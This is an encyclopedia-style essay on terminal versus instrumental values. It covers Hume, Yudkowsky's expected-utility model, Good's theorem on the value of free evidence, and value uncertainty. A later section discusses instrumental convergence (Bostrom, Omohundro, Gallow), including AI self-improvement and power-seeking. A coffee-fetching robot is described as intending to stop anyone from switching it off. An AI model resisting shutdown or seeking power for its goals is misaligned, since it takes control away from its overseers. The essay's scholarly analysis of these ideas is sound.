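# Terminal Values and Rational Agents: Whether to Discover and Follow Them, and How Instrumental Goals Serve Them

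## What terminal and instrumental values are

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent wants as a means to something else it wants. For example, someone who wants to eat chocolate might pick up their car keys so they can drive to a shop and buy some. Eating the chocolate is the terminal value, while having the keys, getting to the shop and buying the chocolate are instrumental values. An "agent" here is anything that chooses between actions, which includes some computer programs as well as people.

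The distinction matters to several questions about rationality. Does an agent that reasons well have reason to learn about the world, whatever its terminal values are? If it doesn't know what it ultimately wants, should it try to find out? If it finds out, should it act on those values as they stand, criticise them, or let them change? Most of the work on these questions comes from philosophy and decision theory. AI researchers also study them because they have to give goals to the agents they build.

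The best-known argument that people have terminal values comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Hume allowed that the man might instead say he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but then he could give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that reasons of this kind cannot go back forever, so people must want something for its own sake. The argument is good, but it does not show that all of one person's wants lead to the same end, or that the end stays the same over time. The twentieth-century philosopher Monroe Beardsley did not accept the argument and held that all value is derived from something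 else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out his case.

"Intrinsic value", "final end" and "end in itself" are older names for much the same thing as "terminal value". They can mislead, because an agent's terminal values are whatever it wants for its own sake, while philosophers who write about intrinsic value usually mean what is worth wanting for its own sake. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a short tutorial by Norva Lo, separates the two by asking readers whether they desire anything for its own sake that they do not think valuable in itself, and many people could answer yes.

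### A decision in four parts

English does little to separate means from ends. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) noted in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people use the same verb in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". He first tried defining an instrumental value as one whose desirability is strictly conditional on its expected consequences, and a terminal value as one that is desirable without any such condition. He immediately gave a counterexample. If saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would not save her. His wish to save her therefore does depend on consequences, yet it would be silly to say that he wanted her alive merely as a means.

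To get round this he described a very simple decision-maker with four parts:

- the possible outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies;
- the possible actions: give her penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1; without it the figures are 0.3 and 0.7.

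The decision-maker then works out the *expected utility* of each action A. It multiplies the utility of every outcome O by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin comes to 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it comes to 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The decision-maker picks the action with the higher figure and gives the penicillin.

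Terminal values appear only in the utility function. An outcome here means everything that follows from the action, so "she recovers" and "she recovers and then the Earth perishes" are different outcomes with different utilities. This resolves the black hole puzzle, because an agent can care about his sister for her own sake and still assign the second outcome a very low utility.

Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, but the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers. Yudkowsky illustrates the confusion with an old argument that everybody is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only for the happiness it brings her, which is a claim about utilities, since it means she ranks outcomes only by her own state of mind. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must still have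 valued that choice above the others. This reply is about expected utility, and it would be true of any agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, whatever the agent cared about. To learn what the mother wants, one has to look at the outcome she was aiming for, which was that her son be alive, not that she believe he was. People may still be selfish, but the fact that they do what they choose to do doesn't establish it.

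Penicillin does not appear in the agent's utility function. He values it only because he believes it makes his sister more likely to survive. If he instead believed she had a 0.3 chance of surviving with the drug and 0.9 without it, he would fight to keep it away from her, even though his utility function had not changed. For the same reason, two people can share terminal values and still want opposite things. Yudkowsky's example is a dispute over a gun ban in which one side thinks the ban would lower crime and the other thinks it would raise it. Both want less crime, mostly as a means to people living and being happy. He thought other disputes, such as the one over female circumcision, are about terminal values.

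Strictly speaking, this simple model has no instrumental values, because each action leads straight to an outcome. Someone throws a rock and an apple lies on the ground, but the model leaves out the rock's flight and the shaking branch. Instrumental values appear once the model represents events as a causal chain. Suppose that some state B tends to bring about C, however B itself came about. An agent that wants C can then look for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. This takes much less work than treating every sequence of acts as a separate option, since the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A person who notices that shooting himself in the foot is a poor first move, for example, can rule out every plan that begins that way.

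On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut that works only where the means, B, leads to the end, C. Being inside a car usually leads to driving it, but not if the driver got in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, so the driver has no wish to get in that way. An agent can go wrong by continuing to pursue B after B has stopped leading to C.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, makes the same distinction between reward and value. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use the *reward* in a state to express a person's terminal goals. The *value* of a state reflects instrumental goals. It is the total reward that an agent starting there and acting optimally can expect, measured against the best achievable long-run average. Their smallest example has three states, with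 rewards of 0, −1 and some large number M. The agent can reach the third state only by passing through the second, so the second is undesirable in itself but well worth entering. They then prove that if a program's reward function mixes even a little value into the reward, M is large enough, and the third state takes long enough to reach again, the program's best policy is to stay in the second state forever, where the person's true reward is −1 at every step.

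### Telling means from ends

An observer cannot always tell from a choice whether it reflects a terminal or an instrumental value. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI assistant observes Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

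Alice's response to news would show whether she values something terminally or instrumentally. In Yudkowsky's example of a trip to buy chocolate, the driver has the keys in his pocket when the radio announces that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. He no longer wants the keys, the car or the drive, but he still wants chocolate. This gives a general test, which one might call the *broken-link test*, of whether an agent still wants the means after learning that it no longer leads to the end. If Alice hears that vegetables do nothing for her health and switches to ice cream, she was eating them as a means.

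A companion test guarantees the result instead of cutting it off. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if it would find some other action just as good were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. A gardener who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. He would still have lit the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect. In the paper's causal diagrams, an intended outcome must lie on a path where the decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences the agent's utility.

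This second test identifies both means and ends, but doesn't distinguish between them. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished, because it would skip any of these steps that was going to happen anyway. Showing that the beans are only a means requires breaking the link between beans and coffee. If the robot loses interest in beans when it learns that no machine in the building will ever make coffee again, it never wanted them for themselves.

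The broken-link test can mislead when a means serves several ends. In Lo's tutorial, John wants to visit Mary so that he can borrow her car for the weekend and play with her dog, whose company is one of the few things he values for their own sake. The car is at the garage for repairs, and the dog died last week. If John learned only about the car, he would still want to visit, and a hasty observer might wrongly conclude that he valued visiting for its own sake. He would lose his reasons to visit only after learning about both, so a tester has to break every link, not just the obvious one. The test can also mislead when an agent carries on out of habit or does not believe what it has heard.

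The opposite result can also mislead. Suppose Alice likes the taste of vegetables a little and the taste of ice cream much more. When she learns that vegetables won't help her health, she stops eating them, even though she wanted them partly for their own sake. So it is better to look at how much someone's desire for a thing weakens when they learn it won't serve a further goal, and whether any desire remains.

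Something often does remain, because one thing can be both a means and an end. A person may want freedom because it makes for happiness and also want it regardless. Owning a dog can be a goal in itself and a way of having company. Christine Korsgaard, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, gave a harder case: beautifully enamelled frying pans, which people may value for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. If such a pan becomes useless, its owner may stop caring about it, and the broken-link test would then count it as a mere means. Yudkowsky's model can accommodate the pan by giving utility to the whole outcome of owning a beautiful pan that works. But terminal values then look less like a short list of goods and more like a ranking of entire situations.

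Some values are terminal only within a particular plan. A student may get good grades in order to get a job, and the job is the end of that plan, although he presumably wants it for something else. Writers on AI usually reserve the term for values at the top of the hierarchy of goals, according to *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

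### Three kinds of agent

Whether an agent has anything to discover about its terminal values depends on how it is put together.

Yudkowsky's decision-maker has an *explicit utility function*, which includes the numbers 1 and 0 and which it uses every time it chooses. It may be badly wrong about penicillin, but it doesn't need to find out what it ultimately wants. Terminal values are seldom this explicit in real programs. A simple chess program may maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead, and JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek treat that as an instrumental value serving an implicit terminal value of winning. On that view, finding an explicit score inside a system does not settle what the system's terminal value is.

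Another sort of agent has values that are *implicit in its behaviour and feelings*. It has no internal list of them, but they show in what it does, what it regrets and what it gives up on learning that a means no longer serves its end. Yudkowsky thought human beings were like this. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel as different as sight and sound, so people have to work out which of their convictions depend on others, and they can get this wrong. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams described the material such an inquiry would draw on, which he called the agent's "subjective motivational set". It includes desires, dispositions to evaluate things, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to people and long-term projects. He pointed out that an agent may not know everything in its own set. It therefore makes some sense to advise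 an agent of this sort to find out what it ultimately values.

Some agents may have *no settled terminal values*. Their wants might conflict without any fact about which matters more, or shift with mood and circumstance, so an honest search would give different answers on different days. Williams warned against treating the motivational set as fixed, since imagining a prospect more vividly can create or destroy a desire. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek go further and say it is unknown whether people have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. If people do not, advice to discover one's terminal values looks more like advice to invent them.

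### Two senses of "should"

Someone who says that an agent should do something may be judging by the agent's own standards or by outside ones. Williams drew this contrast by distinguishing two readings of "A has a reason to do this". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if doing it would serve some motive that A has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are. In his example, taken from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motive that enlisting would serve. His family know this and still say he has a reason, so they must mean it in the external sense. Williams doubted that external claims are ever true, but many philosophers disagree.

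"By its own lights" can mean relative to an agent's aims and beliefs, or relative to its aims and the facts. A man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. Given his aims and beliefs, he should mix it with tonic and drink it, but given his aims and the facts, he should not. Williams preferred the second answer and said that the man has no reason to drink it, though he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls the first position a "subjective" desire-based theory of what an agent ought to do, and the second an "objective" one. It contrasts both with value-based theories, on which the ends an agent ought to pursue depend on what is good and not on what the agent desires. The difference shows in the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows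 which button will do it. On either desire-based theory he ought to press the button, because doing so fits his aims, his beliefs and the facts, while on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to.

People who argue that learning and clear thinking serve any terminal value use "should" in the own-lights sense, as they must if their argument is to apply to the madman too. Those who urge an agent to find out what it ultimately values use the same sense, but they count values the agent has not yet recognised. Among those who hold that reason can judge ends, some ask only whether an agent's ends would survive its own reflection, while others appeal to a standard that binds the agent whether or not it cares. Whether an agent should let its values change also depends on whether the change is judged by its present or future values, since the two may support opposite answers.

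### Instrumental and epistemic rationality

*Instrumental rationality* is choosing means that serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. *Epistemic rationality* is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, defined both by their results, instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values and epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. For example, a person who believes there is a bookcase in a room that has none has an inaccurate belief, and finds this out on going to fetch a book. The man with the petrol is instrumentally rational by the first definition, because he chooses well given what he believes, but not by Yudkowsky's, because he achieves nothing he values. The word "systematically" narrows this gap somewhat, since a good method can still fail once.

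It is hard to state exactly what instrumental rationality requires. The obvious rule is that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to take the means. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way objects that a student who intends to pass a class, and believes that cheating is the only way, would then be obliged to cheat, and could have created that obligation just by forming the intention. One popular repair forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing a means necessary for it, and failing to take the means. The student can then comply either by cheating or by giving up on passing. Way notes objections to the repair, among them that nobody has satisfactorily explained why an agent should care about obeying it. Still, unlike the obvious rule, it allows that an agent whose means and ends do not fit can sometimes fix the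 problem by dropping the end.

Whether an end is something an agent wants or something it intends also affects what is rational. Way observes that it is not irrational to want both to finish a paper tonight and to see a film on its last showing, even though one want will go unmet. It is irrational, however, to intend to do both. Terminal values are more like wants, in that an agent can have many that compete. The utility function represents how the agent trades them off.

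Instrumental rationality takes the agent's beliefs as given, so errors in those beliefs carry over into the agent's choices. The brother in the earlier example thinks that penicillin is dangerous, so he withholds it from his sister. Given his beliefs, the choice is faultless. But if her true chance of survival is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it, his choice cuts that chance by two thirds.

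## The view that learning and reasoning well serve any terminal value

The brother would have served his own end better if he had looked up penicillin before deciding. Many philosophers and decision theorists think that any agent, whatever its terminal values, has reason to learn about the world and think carefully before acting.

This view draws on Hume's account of reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions. He meant that reasoning can establish what is true and which means lead to which ends, but not what anyone ought to want for its own sake. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief about what exists or if the person chose means that would not work, and that in both cases the fault was in the belief. On his account, it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction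 of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

Hume's account still leaves reason with plenty to do, since false beliefs and useless means can frustrate any desire at all. Decision theorists have turned this thought into an argument with four steps:

1. What an agent should choose depends on how much it wants each outcome and how probable each outcome is given each action.
2. If the agent can get evidence for free before it chooses, the expected utility of looking first is never lower than that of choosing at once.
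3. The proof of this makes no mention of what the agent wants.
4. So an agent that meets the conditions of the proof has no reason to refuse free evidence, whatever its terminal values are, and it has a positive reason to accept evidence that might change its choice.

The second step is a theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

### Good's theorem

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B race tomorrow, and you can bet on either horse or neither. A winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet costs $2, so a bet is worth placing only if the horse has more than a 2/3 chance of winning. You think rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains and B has a 3/4 chance if it is sunny, so you think each horse has a 1/2 chance overall. You can get an accurate weather forecast for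 free.

Treating dollars as utilities, backing A in the rain is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4. The other figures come out the same way:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of sunshine | No forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back A | 1/4 | −5/4 | −1/2 |
| Back B | −5/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If you decide now, your best option is to stay out, which is worth $0. If you hear the forecast first, you will back whichever horse the weather favours, which is worth $0.25 in either case. The forecast is therefore worth $0.25 to you.

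Good's proof does the same thing for any table. Suppose an observation has several possible results, and result k has probability p(k). Write U(a, k) for the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen result k. The values of the two policies are:

Deciding now = max over a of Σ p(k) × U(a, k)

Learning first = Σ p(k) × [max over a of U(a, k)]

The first line averages along each row of the table and picks the best average. The second picks the best entry in each column and averages those. Good showed that the average of the maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the averages. Let a\* be the action the agent would choose if it decided now. Whatever the result k, the best action given that result is at least as good as a\*:

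max over a of U(a, k) ≥ U(a\*, k)

Multiplying both sides by p(k) and adding up over all the results gives the value of learning first on the left and the value of a\*, which is the value of deciding now, on the right. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

After looking at the evidence, an agent can still do what it had planned, and sometimes it will see a better option. The theorem rules out only losses that the agent could have expected in advance, so the agent may still be unlucky. If the forecast is rain, you back A, but a quarter of the time B wins and you end up $2 worse off than if you had never heard the forecast.

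*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Ayer was criticising the theory that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On this theory, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Both probabilities are correct, so why should anyone prefer to bet on the second? Good answered that an agent who uses more evidence expects to do better by its own standards. He applied this even to evidence the agent already has, by treating it as a record the agent can choose to consult.

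Several people had the idea before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s but never published it. Janina Hosiasson published hers in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Hosiasson gave two arguments about a person who makes a long series of bets. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen, and shows that a better-informed bettor will gain at least as much as a less-informed one. The second drops that assumption and compares only the gains the bettor expects. Good's theorem is of the second kind. It applies even to agents with odd beliefs, but it guarantees only an improvement as judged by those beliefs.

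Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks these authors' main contribution was a definition more than a theorem. They defined the practical value of a set of beliefs as the utility of whatever option those beliefs lead the agent to pick. If that is right, evidence is useful for so many ends because its value comes from the ends that the agent's choices serve.

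### Changing what the agent wants

The proof depends little on the content of the utilities. For example, a second bettor at the same race who wants to lose as much money as possible has the same table with every sign reversed. Without the forecast, he will back either horse and expect to lose half a dollar, which is worth 1/2 to him. With the forecast, he can back the horse less suited to the forecast weather, which is worth 5/4. The forecast is therefore worth 3/4 to him, three times as much as it is to an ordinary bettor.

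If these two people both hear that it will rain, they agree that A will probably win, but their ends still differ, so one backs A and the other backs B. Learning can settle a dispute between people who differ only about the facts, as in Yudkowsky's gun-ban example. When people differ about ends, more knowledge may just make each of them better at opposing the other. The argument also gives no reason to think that an agent's ends are good, since the madman who wants a nuclear war also has reason to check which button starts it.

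An agent may even have reason to keep others ignorant. Good pointed out in a later paper, which Neth cites, that the theorem does not carry over to whether someone else should learn more before deciding. For example, the madman would much rather his guards didn't know what he is planning, though they would do better to know.

Information is useless to an agent when the same action is best whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose a third bettor only wants a ticket with A's name on it. He will back A in any weather, so the forecast is useless to him. Likewise, someone buying a vacuum cleaner need not read the remaining reviews once nothing in them could change the purchase, even if reading them took no time.

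A version of the theorem applies to people who care about the truth for its own sake. As Pettigrew reports, Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that gathering evidence never lowers the accuracy an agent expects its beliefs to have, and often raises it. A person who wants accurate beliefs as an end may therefore have reason to learn something that will never affect a practical decision. But that reason depends on having this end, so it does not support a claim about every agent.

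### The conditions of the proof

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, took care to bring out assumptions that Good had left implicit, and Neth adds others. Together they come to roughly this:

- The agent maximises expected utility and has a definite probability for each state of the world.
- Its actions neither affect the states it is unsure about nor give evidence of them.
- Looking is free. It takes no time or effort, it leaves the world as it was, and the agent afterwards has the same options, which lead to outcomes it values exactly as before.
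- What it learns is true, and it knows beforehand what the possible results are.
- It is certain that it will update by *conditionalization*, adopting as its new probabilities its earlier ones conditional on what it has learned, and that it will then choose the best action.
- Its utility function does not change as it learns.

These are strong conditions, and without them free information can leave an agent worse off. Skyrms gives a comic example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello must keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it.

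The requirement that looking be free also limits the agent's ends. If the agent hates knowing tomorrow's weather, then winning a dollar after hearing the forecast is worse for it than winning a dollar in ignorance, so the forecast is not free. "Any terminal value" therefore has to mean any terminal value that isn't partly about what the agent knows. A wish to know things is a harmless exception, since it only adds to the reasons for learning.

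Some decision theorists think the conclusion is so plainly right that they use it to test theories of rational choice. They say that "look before you leap" is common sense, and that a theory must be mistaken if it would have people pay to avoid free evidence. Neth objects that expected utility theory fails the same test once agents are unsure how they will respond to evidence. Even if his objection succeeds, Good's theorem still holds for agents who meet its conditions.

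### From evidence to thinking

People improve their decisions by reasoning from what they already know, as well as by observing. Good's theorem, as described so far, concerns learning from observation and does not seem to cover this kind of reasoning. The ideal agent of the standard theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it could learn nothing by reasoning further.

Skyrms extended the theorem to an agent who merely thinks. He assumed very little about how the thinking works, except that the agent trusts it. This means that if the agent supposes it will assign probability x to a claim after thinking, its present probability for the claim on that supposition is also x, so its possible future probabilities average out to its present one.

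The horse race illustrates the rest of the argument, which is geometrical. Let x be your probability that A will win. Backing A is worth 3x − 2, backing B is worth 1 − 3x, and staying out is worth 0. The value of the best option falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1/3, stays at 0 until 2/3, and climbs back to 1, so its graph is a shallow trough. At present x is 1/2, and your best option is worth 0. If thinking will move x to either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal probability, your best option will be worth a quarter of a dollar in either case. The graph never bends downward, so spreading out your probability around its present value can never lower the average height. Ramsey drew a curve like this in his manuscript.

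Thinking takes time, however, and a driver who sees a red light should not deliberate long before braking. Good used the term "type II" rationality for maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar idea for computer programs, treating a computation as an action like any other. Its value is the expected utility of the action the program will choose after computing, minus that of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost through the delay. A program should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

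Suppose you have no forecast but have old race results, and each round of analyzing them takes time worth 15 cents to you. You expect the first round to leave you 3/4 sure of one horse or the other. The bet would then be worth 25 cents, so you should do the analysis. A second round would leave you either 90% or 60% sure of the same horse, with equal probability. At 90% the bet is worth 70 cents, and at 60% you would stay out. The average is 35 cents, only 10 cents more than you can already expect, so you should stop after the first round and place your bet.

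Looking one round ahead like this can make an agent stop too early. A calculation that can't change the decision on its own might still be needed for a second one that could. Considering every possible sequence of calculations would avoid this mistake but would take a great deal of calculation, so a real program has to use estimates.

This argument, like the one about evidence, applies whatever the agent wants. But how much a delay matters depends on its goal, so an agent that wants something done at once should think less than one that can wait.

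### Rationality as a convergent instrumental goal

Several writers on AI have concluded that agents with very different ends can be expected to want to become better at learning and thinking, because both help with almost any end. Bostrom (2012) based this conclusion on two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

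Hume's view that belief alone cannot move anyone to act would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might have desires strong enough to override that motivation. He admits a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

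The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) argued that intelligent systems will find ways to improve themselves and will want to be rational. Omohundro (2009) summarized the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk*. A system that finds a better algorithm, or a way to learn faster, will do better at its goal from then on, so even a small improvement can bring benefits many times greater than the effort it took. The system also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up petrol and time, and never be better off by their own standards. Competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of its weaknesses in advance, and would remove them if doing so did not take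 too many resources.

This argument rests on the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Omohundro takes the theorem to show that an agent must behave as though it maximised expected utility or be open to exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. The theorem shows that other decision procedures can lose resources for nothing in certain circumstances, but an agent may seldom be in those circumstances, or may find that rebuilding itself would use more resources than the occasional loss. The paper also points out that some people do not want to improve themselves. It finds strong support in Omohundro's paper for the claim that an ordinary AI design *could* develop such drives, since each change would help the AI with its original goal. The claim that it very probably *would*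 develop them needs further assumptions.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, defend a qualified version of Omohundro's claim. They imagine a machine that cares only about paperclips and makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more of them. They say a rational agent does better than an irrational one in almost any situation, with two exceptions. The first is an agent whose final goal partly involves being irrational. The second is an agent that others treat worse because they know it is rational. For instance, people may give in more readily to a threat from someone they think is mad enough to carry it out.

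Even without these exceptions, intelligence is worth having only as long as there is something to use it for. *The Superintelligent Will* gives the example, in its notes, of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

### Gallow's objection

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* is the most thorough criticism of the convergence thesis. It separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one. The first is that an agent would be better placed to achieve its goals if it had some advantage, and the second is that it is rational for the agent to pursue that advantage. The first can be true when the second is false. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not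 show* also argues that the two claims may need separate treatment. The distinction matters because only the second claim bears on what an agent will do.

The drawbacks of learning and reasoning can easily outweigh the benefits. Suppose that a superintelligent machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its own mind first would delay the milk. The value-of-computation rule also implies that the machine should skip this improvement, so a defender of the view can accept the example. But the example shows that "almost any agent will seek more intelligence" does not follow directly from "intelligence is useful for almost any goal".

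To find out how strong the tendency is, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what the machine wants. He represents its desires by assigning a random number to each complete way the world could be. The numbers are independent of each other, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. In a single decision between any two actions, the machine is then equally likely to prefer either one.

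With three or more actions, the odds need not be even. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the machine is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain outcome can be very good or very bad by the machine's standards. The value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average of many random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle and is seldom the best. Gallow argues that this, if anything, makes the machine less likely to choose cognitive enhancement, because it cannot foresee what it would choose after making itself cleverer. Of the goals on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds a general bias only towards preserving the agent's present desires.

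This is compatible with Good's theorem, which implies that even an agent with random desires should want free evidence. Most agents in Gallow's model don't meet the theorem's conditions, because hardly any of their evidence is free. The model treats winning a dollar after hearing the forecast and winning a dollar without hearing it as different outcomes, and how much an agent wants one is unrelated to how much it wants the other. The agent is therefore as likely to dislike having heard the forecast as to like it.

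How much this matters depends on whether real or likely agents resemble the ones in the model, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. An agent that wants paperclips will be almost indifferent between two worlds that have equally many paperclips and differ only in whether it once read a weather report. The model gives worlds random, independent values, so this pattern almost never appears in it. In an online exchange with a critic, Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every decision rather than about one chosen example. He also asked what the right way to spread probability over possible desires would be, if his is wrong. Any argument that appeals to "most possible goals" needs some answer to that question.

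Gallow's own model gives a little support to learning. He finds that when decisions come in sequence, the machine is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later, other things being equal. In the horse race, someone who bets without the forecast has three options. Someone who listens first has nine possible plans, because they can choose any of the three options for rain and any of the three for sunshine. So even a machine with random desires would be somewhat more likely to listen than not. The case for the machine rebuilding its own mind is weaker, because doing so takes resources and the results are harder to foresee.

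Predicting what an agent will try to learn is harder than predicting that it will accept useful information when it gives up nothing to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but concludes that the claim may have limited use for prediction, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what it wants. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Information is hard to rank for the same reason. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that one experiment is at least as useful as another for every possible decision only when the second amounts to the first with random noise added. Most pairs of experiments are not related in this way, so which is more useful depends on the agent's ends. Tide tables, for example, would help the machine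 that counts sand on Boracay but probably not one that computes the digits of pi.

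## The view that an agent should find out what it ultimately values

An agent that doesn't know what it wants can't tell what would be useful to it. People are often in this position. Someone may know the pay, hours and colleagues at two jobs and still be unsure which she wants, because she is unsure what matters most to her. This is *value uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ultimately values rather than about facts. Some philosophers think such an agent should try to learn about its own values before it acts, much as a bettor would listen to a free weather forecast.

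Suppose Ruth must choose between moving back to the town where her friends live (X) and taking a research post abroad (Y). She knows what each would be like, but she is unsure what she ultimately wants. It could be the company of people she loves (hypothesis 1) or to discover things (hypothesis 2). She gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

| | Hypothesis 1: company | Hypothesis 2: discovery | Expected value |
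|---|---|---|---|
| X: move home | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y: take the post | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If Ruth chooses now, she should move home, which has an expected value of 5. If she finds out first, she will move home on hypothesis 1 and take the post on hypothesis 2, for an expected value of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9. Finding out is therefore worth 4 to her.

This applies Good's theorem to facts about Ruth instead of the weather. The theorem requires that the agent's utility function stay the same as the agent learns, and Ruth's does, provided that her values count as part of the outcome. "Moving home, when what she wants is company" is worth 10 both before and after she finds out what she wants, and only her probabilities change. The off-switch game, which models a machine that is unsure what a human wants and can let the human decide whether to switch it off, uses a similar calculation.

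Reflection can help Ruth even if it doesn't make her certain. Suppose a month of it would leave her 90% sure of one hypothesis or the other, with equal probability. If she became 90% sure of the first, moving home would be worth 9, and if she became 90% sure of the second, the post would be worth 7.2. The average is 8.1, so the month is worth 3.1 to her, not counting the time and effort it takes.

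### The common-scale problem

This calculation is flawed because it adds numbers from different hypotheses. Multiplying all of hypothesis 2's numbers by ten makes the post worth 80 if Ruth values discovery. The post then has an expected value of 40, while moving home still has an expected value of 5, so she should take the post. Yet hypothesis 2 still describes the same preferences, because a utility function represents how an agent ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes, and multiplying every number by ten doesn't change those rankings. Any factor above 1.25 would change Ruth's choice, and neither hypothesis alone determines which factor is right.

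If finding out takes no effort, Ruth should do it whatever the factor is, because once she knows which hypothesis is true, she will use only that hypothesis's numbers. With a factor of k, learning first is worth 5 + 4k, while choosing now is worth 5 or 4k, whichever is larger. If finding out does take effort, whether she should do it depends on the factor. Suppose the effort would offset 2 units of value. At the original scale, learning first would gain her 4 before subtracting the effort, so she should do it. If the right factor is one tenth, it would gain her only 0.4, so she should move home without finding out.

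Philosophers have studied this problem mostly in connection with moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who can save five people by killing one. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and to a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To work out which option is better in expectation, she needs to know whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than a killing is according to the other theory, but it is unclear what could make either answer true.

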